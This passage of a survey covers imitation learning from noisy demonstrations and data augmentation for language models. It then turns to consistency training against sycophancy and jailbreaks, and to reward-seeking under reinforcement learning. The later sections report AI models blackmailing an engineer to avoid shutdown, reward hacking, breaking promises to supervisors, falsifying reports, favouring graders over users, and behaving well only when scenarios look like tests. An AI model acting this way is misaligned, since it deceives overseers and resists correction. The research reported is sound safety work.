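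A learner with memory could avoid this problem by observing the effect of its first action. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in some one-dimensional systems. Their 2ᵀ bound requires a state with more dimensions, and the number required grows slowly with the length of the task. They deliberately constructed these worst cases, so mistakes may do much less harm in ordinary robot tasks.

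Still, when they trained a neural network on one of the stable systems, its error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while its performance in deployment declined. A developer who relied on the held-out error would have kept training and made the policy worse.

Errors compound less when the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as words or chess moves. Such a learner can match the expert exactly on most steps, while one that outputs continuous values, such as motor forces, is nearly always slightly wrong. Earlier results show that, with a fixed list of actions, error grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of steps.

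### What noisy demonstrations guarantee

The lower bounds apply to demonstrations without noise, so changing the demonstrations can avoid them. Laskey and colleagues had given an early argument for this. They scored each step's error between 0 and 1 and proved that

|error on noisy demonstrations − error on the learner's own path| ≤ T × √(D/2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's paths differ from the noisy expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state and no noise is added, D is infinite as soon as the learner acts differently. Gaussian noise makes every action possible, so D is finite, much as adding foggy photographs made C finite in the coverage bound. But neither total error can exceed T, so the bound is informative only when D is below 2.

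Zhang and colleagues proved a stronger result for a mixture of half clean and half noisy demonstrations, with noise of size σ:

trajectory error ≤ K × (T/σ²) × on-expert error on the mixture

K depends on the system and the policies but not on T, so making a task ten times longer multiplies the limit by ten if the on-expert error stays the same. The lower bound for clean demonstrations, by contrast, grows exponentially with T. The factor of 1/σ² appears for the same reason as in the scalar example, where smaller noise made a bad slope harder to detect.

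The theorem assumes that the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially while the expert is in control. The system, the expert and the learner must also respond smoothly, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Robots that grasp or push things may violate the smoothness assumption, since forces can change abruptly on contact.

The noise does not have to imitate the learner's particular mistakes, because both enter the system through actions and the system amplifies both in the same way. Random noise therefore pushes the state furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, which is where the learner most needs examples.

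### Choosing the noise and keeping clean demonstrations

Strong noise can also keep the expert away from the states that matter most. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an expert that returns the state to zero in a single step and, without noise, keeps it there. When noise is added in many dimensions, the state is nearly always some distance from zero, roughly in proportion to σ. A learner could match the expert at all of those noisy states and still act wrongly at zero, where it will spend most of its time in deployment. They proved that the resulting trajectory error can be of order σ⁴ even if the learner fits every noisy demonstration perfectly, although one clean demonstration would be enough to reveal the mistake.

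Keeping some clean demonstrations therefore lets developers use stronger noise. For training on noisy demonstrations alone, Zhang and colleagues derived a limit of J/σ² + σ², leaving out constants and the length of the task, where J is the on-expert error. If J is 0.0001, this limit is lowest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. Adding clean demonstrations removes the second term. If the system is smooth enough to allow σ = 0.5 and J stays the same, the limit falls to 0.0004.

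DART chooses the noise by measuring the learner's errors:

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. On held-out demonstrations, compare the policy's actions with the expert's, and calculate how large the differences are and which motor commands tend to be wrong together.
3. Create Gaussian noise with the same pattern, and scale it to the total error expected of the final policy.
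4. Record more demonstrations with this noise, retrain on all the data, and repeat.

The third step requires a guess, because nobody knows the final policy's error until the data collection is over.

### Tests on simulated and real robots

The main alternative is DAgger, a 2011 method that trains the learner on its own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did with their driving model. In each round, the expert supplies the right action for the states the learner has reached, and the learner retrains. DAgger requires letting a half-trained robot act, and people find it tedious to correct a robot they are not controlling.

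Laskey and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling, using another trained network as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four. On the most complex body, a humanoid with 17 motor commands, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time.

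They also measured each learner's error on the demonstrations and on its own paths. The two errors were closer with DART and DAgger than with clean demonstrations, so the training error better predicted the error in use.

Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 clean demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after clean demonstrations only, in 79% with DART, and in 72% with DART at a higher noise level. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. Their theory assumes that noise does not affect the actions the expert intends, which is more likely to be true of a program than of a person.

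Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler procedure on two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a humanoid. They added the same fixed level of noise to every motor command and collected all the data in one round. DAgger and DART had the same number of demonstrations, split over five rounds. On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise matched both methods. On the humanoid, the simple noise was more reliable than either, though the published comparison omits error bars.

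In other tests on HalfCheetah, with noise that changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, learners trained on the expert's intended actions improved, while those trained on the noisy actions failed badly. The share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

The success of equal noise seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that it worked poorly and produced unsafe policies. The difference is probably due to the size of the noise. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for each motor command, whereas Zhang and colleagues' strongest noise for the humanoid was about 0.06 per command. In a further test, Laskey and colleagues gave the noise a random pattern across the commands. This noise matched DART when its overall size was right, but errors could be drastically higher when it was too large or too small.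 Getting the size right therefore seems to matter more than copying the pattern of the learner's errors, but developers still have to find that size.

### Noise and long action sequences

Many robots use action chunking, another remedy for compounding error. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several before receiving a new observation. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with long enough sequences, this can keep the trajectory error within a constant multiple of the on-expert error, however long the task. Their proof requires a system that is stable without feedback. In the scalar example, a deviation doubles at every step without feedback, so it would grow 32-fold during a five-step sequence. On HalfCheetah, which is also unstable without feedback, action chunking performed very poorly.

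If robots need to execute long sequences of actions without looking mainly because errors compound, training on noisy demonstrations should let them look more often. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), using a simulated robot that attaches a leg to a table. They varied the strength of the noise and kept between 60% and 90% of the demonstrations clean. Moderate noise raised the success rate both when the robot looked after every action and when it executed 8 to 15 actions at a time. Results were worse with too much or too little noise, or with too few clean demonstrations. Adding noise did not clearly favor shorter sequences.

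Zeng and colleagues do not consider this a clean test, for reasons that partly offset each other. Their scripted expert relied on hidden information, such as how long it had already waited. To stop the noise from obscuring the expert's intentions, they gave the learner only a single frame and removed its velocity readings. Noise could also push the robot back to an earlier position after the script had moved to its next stage. Similar scenes then called for different actions, which may favor long sequences.

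Noise also makes long action sequences harder to predict. In the scalar example, an expert at 0.1 intends the action −0.15, and its next action would normally be −0.075. If noise moves the state to zero in between, the recorded next action is 0. A learner predicting both actions from the first state therefore gets inconsistent targets for the second.

Zeng and colleagues argue that long action sequences mostly compensate for the policy's lack of the memory that human experts rely on, rather than for compounding error. Experts pause and hesitate, and a policy that receives only the last two frames cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, so it may wait indefinitely. A long sequence carries it past the pause. When the researchers used experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, having the policy observe again after every action, or nearly every action, worked best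 on all four simulated tasks.

Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from such an expert, the best policy for attaching the table leg executed four actions at a time, but with 200 or more, longer sequences no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues had found that action chunking helped with 50 and 100 demonstrations on a different task, so both results may be right.

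When the expert relied on memory, giving the policy a longer history reduced the need for long action sequences more clearly than adding noise did. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best policy with two frames of history executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The best policy with eight frames executed two at a time and succeeded in 18, though a difference of three trials could be due to chance.

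## Language models fine-tuned on varied and noisy prompts

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. The model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. These prompts are usually tidy, whereas real users mistype or omit words and mention their own opinions.

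For text, rewording, misspelling or reframing a prompt produces an altered sample, provided the correct answer stays the same. For example, "Translate sentence French" is still a request for a French translation. But even a small edit can change the correct answer, since deleting "not" can reverse an instruction.

### Misspelled and shuffled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added six kinds of noise to instructions from a collection of about 123,000 examples. One kind removed common words such as "the" and "of". The others shuffled, deleted, replaced or misspelled about a quarter of an instruction's words, or inserted a similar number of new ones. The rest of the prompt, such as a paragraph to summarize, stayed the same. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on mixtures with 0% to 100% noisy instructions.

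The table gives the percentage of correct answers by three of the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. In the noisy tests, every instruction contained noise. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen 7B, clean | Qwen 7B, noisy | Qwen 72B, clean | Qwen 72B, noisy | Llama 70B, clean | Llama 70B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
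| None | 66.7 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 68.1 |
| Clean instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 | 83.8 | 70.8 | 81.8 | 70.1 |
| Half of them noisy | 67.0 | 54.8 | 83.3 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 70.6 |

Qwen 7B scored 4.2 points higher on noisy tests after noisy fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning, and no lower on clean tests. But it had scored just as well on noisy tests before any fine-tuning, so the noise had only prevented the damage that clean fine-tuning caused. The differences were less than a point in the two larger models. Llama 70B gained a little more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Fine-tuning it entirely on noisy instructions instead of clean ones raised its score from 71.4% to 72.8% on noisy questions and from 78.1% to 78.6% on clean ones.

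The tests used the same six kinds of noise as the training, so they don't show how well the models handle unfamiliar noise. Testing an image classifier on corruptions it has trained on has the same weakness. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are also hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 7B scored 79.9% on clean problems, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were noisy, and 42.7% when all of them were. More noise should not make a test easier, so something other than robustness probably affected these scores.

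Some of the alterations changed the question itself. Llama 70B could pick the sentence with the correct adjective order when the instruction contained misspellings, but it failed when the noise replaced "correct" with "following". Shuffling every word of the training instructions did not harm Llama 8B. Its scores on two clean tests rose by 1.4 and 2.0 points, which could be chance. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models can often infer the task from the rest of the prompt. If so, noisy instructions may teach a model to rely less on the instruction, which would help only when the rest of the prompt makes the task clear.

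The stage at which developers add noise also matters. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), fine-tuning the last four layers of an already trained model on text with altered characters improved its measured response to noise but reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks to nearly zero. Noise inside a model can also weaken its safety training. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to one Llama model's activations, which raised its share of harmful responses from 2% to 32%. They proposed adding such noise during safety training but did not test this.

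### Using the model's own answers as targets

A user's opinion can change a model's answer more than a typing error does. Models tend to agree with what users believe, even when it is false, a habit called sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treated this at Google DeepMind as a problem of data augmentation. Their main method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

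1. Give the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add a misleading remark to the question, such as a user's preference for a wrong option.
3. Train the model to give its recorded answer to the altered question.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. If the remark reduces this probability to 0.4, the loss is 0.92. Training that restores the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11.

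Irpan and colleagues compared this with matching the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads the prompt. Write h for the activations on the altered prompt and h₀ for the original model's activations on the plain one. Then

activation loss = average over layers and shared words of ‖h − h₀‖²

The shared words are those after the added remark, where the two prompts are identical. Training on earlier words as well made the model unstable. To check that the idea could work, the researchers first copied the plain prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the altered prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at only one layer raised it from 49% to 65%.

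The table shows how often each trained model avoided a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Matching words | Matching activations | Accuracy: before | Matching words | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
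| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two methods worked about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, gained only 3.2 points from matching words and 0.7 from matching activations, and lost some accuracy with both. The source of the target answers mattered more. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

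Matching words stopped jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, much better than matching activations did. On one test, matching words reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while matching activations reduced it only to 52.2%. But matching words also made the model more cautious in general. It answered 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.1% before the training. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

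### When the plain answer is wrong

Unlike AugMix, the image method described earlier, consistency training does not use the correct answer, so it can make a model consistently wrong. To avoid this in the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when they were phrased plainly.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven methods of consistency training, including the two above. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) and emergent misalignment (misbehaving more widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior). But sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

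Some of these methods sample several answers, score them (for example, by the model's own confidence), and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani proved that this selection makes misbehavior more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and less common if they are less likely to be bad. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are bad and the method picks the highest-scoring of three. The chosen answer is bad 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time if bad answers always score higher than good ones, and 0.4³ = 6% of the time if they always score lower.

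In the experiments, however, fine-tuning on the model's own answers without selection accounted for much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

### Ignoring users who are right

Adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B" to a prompt is a valid alteration only if the remark carries no information about the answer, but it often does because users are often right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly by itself, and its users' suggestions are correct 80% of the time. The model would score 80% by always following the suggestions and 70% by always ignoring them. On a test with only wrong suggestions, always following them would score 0% and always ignoring them 70%.

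In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. They trained two small models with four consistency training methods, which matched words, activations, attention patterns, or how often the model gave the suggested answer. On questions the models got wrong unaided, the researchers suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

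The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared, which during training had always been before the question. For suggestions that originally had similar influence, matching activations in Llama removed 82% of the harmful effect when the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after. Training with suggestions in four positions made word matching effective at the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama it halved the benefit at the beginning.

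All four methods worked less well on kinds of misleading cue absent from training, such as a false argument or a planted earlier answer. Part of the benefit did not depend on the altered prompts. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to plain questions produced two thirds of the reduction that word matching did, although the same procedure made Llama more suggestible.

Gupta and colleagues then tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened the effect on right and wrong suggestions alike. They point instead to reinforcement learning with suggestions that are right half the time and a reward for correct answers, which preserved performance when the suggestion was right. Their own experiments covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without writing out reasoning.

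### Safety training in chat, behavior with tools

Developers also use language models as agents, which use software tools to do things like send emails or run programs. A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out with a tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in text-only chat, but violation rates of up to 85% on the same prompts once tools were available. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to safety with tools. In some cases, models used tools to carry out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

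Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem. In fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded such behavior. Better safety data reduced the misbehavior, and further reinforcement learning did not bring it back.

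The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test scenarios, in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. Average misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% when the researchers used nearly three times as much of this data.

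Another dataset matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, without using tools or making the decision itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior rose to 19%.

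The coverage bound would not have predicted this, because giving advice in a chat is very different from deciding, as an agent, whether to blackmail someone. The improvement may have carried over because the same reasons apply in both situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the format of their reinforcement-learning prompts by adding tool descriptions and more complex background instructions, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model improved faster on the agentic tests, by a small but significant amount.

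*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four safety-trained models still behaved unsafely in simulated multi-step agentic tasks. The researchers then trained the models on such tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness. After the helpfulness training, 84% of the safety improvement remained.

### The case for broader alignment data

Conversations leave out many decisions that a capable agent might face, such as whether to evade human control or how to interpret its own goals. One proposal is to train models directly on these decisions instead of hoping that good behavior in chat extends to them. Developers could also vary features that should not affect the decision, such as the length of the task or the tone of the instructions. The equivalent for the German-trained sign reader would be to add signs that Germany does not use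 and familiar signs in fog. Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, so a small share of unusual examples might be enough here too.

One objection to training on unusual, high-stakes scenarios is that they tend to look like tests. A model could learn to behave well only when a situation seems artificial, and it would earn the same training score as a model that behaves well everywhere. Evaluations that used similar scenarios would also give both models high scores. Placing difficult decisions in many ordinary settings should make them harder to recognize as tests, but the examples would have to resemble real use closely. Variety might also favor reward-seeking, since working out what the grader wants is useful in every setting.

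The Anthropic experiments give some support to both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. The advice data avoids part of this problem because the user faces the dilemmas in it, but the researchers still measured its effect with invented scenarios. They chose models whose original training came before the blackmail test was published, so the models could not have read about it, though they might still have recognized it as artificial.

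More varied training data has not reliably helped models handle new kinds of failure either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) covers guard models, which check other models' output for misbehavior. Training them on more diverse examples consistently improved their detection of scheming, but left their detection of some other kinds of misbehavior unchanged or made it worse.

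Anthropic describes an experiment in which models trained on the same demonstrations of cheese preferences but on different written accounts of the values behind them. The models then expressed different preferences about art and transportation, each in line with the account it had trained on. The demonstrations alone left open how the models would generalize, and the written accounts determined it. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of underspecification in image classifiers.

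## Reinforcement learning on many tasks and the seeking of reward

Varied safety training can help a language model behave well in new situations, but variety may also favor what researchers call reward-seeking, the habit of working out what a grader will check and supplying that. After fine-tuning, developers train language models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, using a grader to score each answer. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code or another model that judges its writing. A model can earn high scores either by becoming good at each task or by reward-seeking.

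Suppose a model is trained on programming, chemistry and legal summaries. Training reinforces the ability to balance chemical equations only on the chemistry tasks, because it doesn't raise scores on the others. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on all three kinds of task, and on any others the developers add, so more varied training may reinforce this habit more.

More varied tasks would also do little to expose reward seeking. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the agents that ran to the end of the level, because they lost reward. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward loses nothing when the task changes, so a high score on many tasks does not show whether the model is trying to do what its developers want.

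### A toy model of the argument

The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* puts this argument into equations. It builds on the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In that model, training favors a pattern of thinking if it leads to behavior that gets the pattern reinforced, and patterns that are likely from the start have an advantage.

The essay sorts every answer into one of two kinds, reward-seeking or not. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking answer, S the average reward for such answers, and L the average reward for all others. Then

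expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

S measures the model's skill at reward-seeking, and L measures the local skill it learns for a particular task. The essay assumes that either kind of answer can eventually earn full reward, that the model improves faster at the kind it produces more often, and that improving at one kind does not help with the other. Training covers all the tasks at once, and learning on one task carries over to similar ones.

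The essay compares the resulting dynamics to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population. If training follows the slope of the expected reward and all N tasks are alike, the rule for reward-seeking can be reconstructed as

rate of change of log(p/(1 − p)) = [1 + (N − 1)c] × p(1 − p) × (S − L)

Here c is the share of a change on one task that carries over to each of the others. When reward-seeking is rare, p(1 − p) is tiny, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Each extra task increases the first factor and so speeds up the growth. While p is small, the solution is approximately

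1/(final p) = 1/(starting p) − [1 + (N − 1)c] × A

where A is the difference S − L added up over the whole of training.

As a made-up example, suppose S stays at 0.8 while L rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 100 units of time and then stays there. The difference averages 0.3 during the rise, so A is 30. Suppose also that c is 1, meaning that reward-seeking carries over fully, and that 0.1% of answers are reward-seeking at the start.

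| Number of tasks | Reward-seeking answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 1% |
| 34 | about 80% |

The last figure comes from the full equation, since the approximation fails once p is large. With fewer tasks, the local skills catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking loses its advantage. If 0.01% of answers are reward-seeking at the start, it takes 334 tasks for them to become the majority. When reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it therefore needs about ten times as many tasks, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

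*Physics of RL* reports a boundary of this kind, roughly straight on such a graph. The boundary kept its general shape in simulations where tasks differed in how quickly the model learned them and how similar they were. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and carries over at least as well as other skills. The boundary follows from the equations, but it is a hypothesis that real training behaves this way. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

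### Useful skills also carry over

One commenter on the essay objected that arithmetic probably also carries over to many tasks, and arithmetic is not reward-seeking. The objection matters because the essay's clearest example compares reward-seeking, which carries over well, with local skills that hardly carry over. Language models also learn general skills, such as checking their work or reading instructions carefully.

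Suppose the other skills in the made-up example carry over as fully as reward-seeking does. With N tasks, L then catches up N times as fast, which divides A by N and cancels the benefit that reward-seeking gets from the extra tasks. Reward-seeking's share stays at about 0.1% however many tasks there are. Variety therefore favors reward-seeking only if it carries over better than the honest alternatives, and the toy model doesn't show whether it does.

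The same commenter also suggested that reward-seeking may depend on local skill. Knowing what a chemistry grader wants is little use to a model that cannot do chemistry, so training might improve its chemistry instead. The essay's author considered a variation in which local skills also raise the reward for reward-seeking answers, and expected reward-seeking to win more easily there. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, and deciding between them requires measurements on real models.

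Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favor equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make these motives less likely by using training techniques that let a well-intentioned model score almost as highly as a model that has them.

### The Price equation and hitchhiking traits

A more general equation describes how any trait of a model's answers changes in training, whether the trait is flattery, length or talk about graders. Give each possible answer a score s for how strongly it shows the trait. Let w be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

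change in average trait = covariance of w and s + average of (w × change in s)

George Price derived this equation in 1970 to describe evolution. The covariance is the average of w × s minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when answers that show more of the trait become more likely. The last term is zero for a trait visible in the text, but it matters when the same answer's score can change, for example because researchers measure the trait inside the network.

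Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint in the prompt, and an update makes each of these answers 1.15 times as likely and each of the others 0.9 times as likely. Let w be the factor for each answer, and let s be 1 if the answer agrees with the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Before the update, the average of w × s is 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46, the average of w is 1 and the average of s is 0.40. The covariance of w and s is therefore 0.46 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.06, so agreement rises from 40% to 46%. This can happen even if the reward depends only on whether answers are correct, provided that answers agreeing with the hint are correct more often.

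In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this process trait hitchhiking. They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then measured how far the model's answers followed wrong hints on 512 other questions.

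Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that was weak at arithmetic probably earned more reward by following such hints. This result complicates a remedy described in the previous section, Gupta, Zhang and Jin's suggestion of reinforcement learning with suggestions that are right half the time. Whether such training teaches a model to judge suggestions or to obey them may depend on how well the model can solve the problems unaided.

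The Price equation closely matched the measured changes in hint-following. But calculating w requires the model from after each update, so the equation described changes that had already happened. The equation is true by definition and doesn't explain why an update favored certain answers. Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside the network but did not test reward-seeking.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast such changes before reinforcement learning begins. In each batch of training, a behavior gains

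constant × share of answers showing it × its average advantage in reward

If a behavior appears in 1% of answers and has an advantage of 2, it gains 0.02 times the constant. A behavior that appears in 50% of answers gains more, 0.05 times the constant, with an advantage of only 0.1. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect. The Beam team compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. They found that a behavior's starting frequency helped predict these gains, but that forecasts were more accurate when they also used its advantage.

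Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report verifying it on real models and several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that each local skill improves more slowly when developers divide the same training among more tasks, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer.

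### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

To measure reward-seeking, researchers need situations where pleasing the grader and serving the user require different actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

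The method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might want double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

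If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the difference of 30 percentage points favors the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how an AI model responds, so the model has no behavior to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve what it said or recognize that it was being tested.

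Stating only the grader's preference would not have worked either. Early trials used another model, which was trained to please OpenAI's leadership. In the documents for those trials, European law favored a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents this kind of inference.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in nearly all the tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already favored the grader, and the researchers think the extra training had not fully overcome that preference.

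For o3, the researchers repeated the procedure with three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. The balance between the other parties changed little, so the trend was probably not just a growing tendency to act on whatever the documents said. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

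The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

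| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it trained on any documents. Both of the early version's rates were well below its original rate, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence than either column alone. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

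The experiment measured a change over one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. It supports the idea that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it did not vary the number of tasks, so it did not test whether variety is the cause. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this more directly by training language models on larger and smaller sets of tasks and measuring how common reward-seeking must be at the start for it to take over.

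The behavior that training rewards also matters. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where editing the tests earned full reward. On one coding-style feature, the average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

They also cite evidence from newer models. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

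### When a reward-seeker would behave well

A reward-seeker behaves well if it expects to be graded and the grader rewards what the developers want. When the late version of o3 had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in 9% of trials, less often than the early version did under either belief about the grader. Reward-seeking can therefore improve behavior as long as the grading is sound and the model knows what the grader rewards.

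*Physics of RL* suggests that a reward-seeker could behave well even with no grader present, if it did what a good grader would reward in that situation. Højmark and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that without a grader, nothing ties the model's behavior to its developers' intentions, and that with a flawed grader, the model will aim for answers that look correct. A model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once nobody can correct it. Both views are conjectures about deployment, and training scores cannot show which is right because a grader is always present in training.

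Training against bad behavior may not solve the problem, since a reward-seeker could learn only which behavior the grader punishes in that setting. Asking a model to choose openly between the grader and the user is an unreliable test of reward-seeking. In one such test, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

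## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour from real conversations

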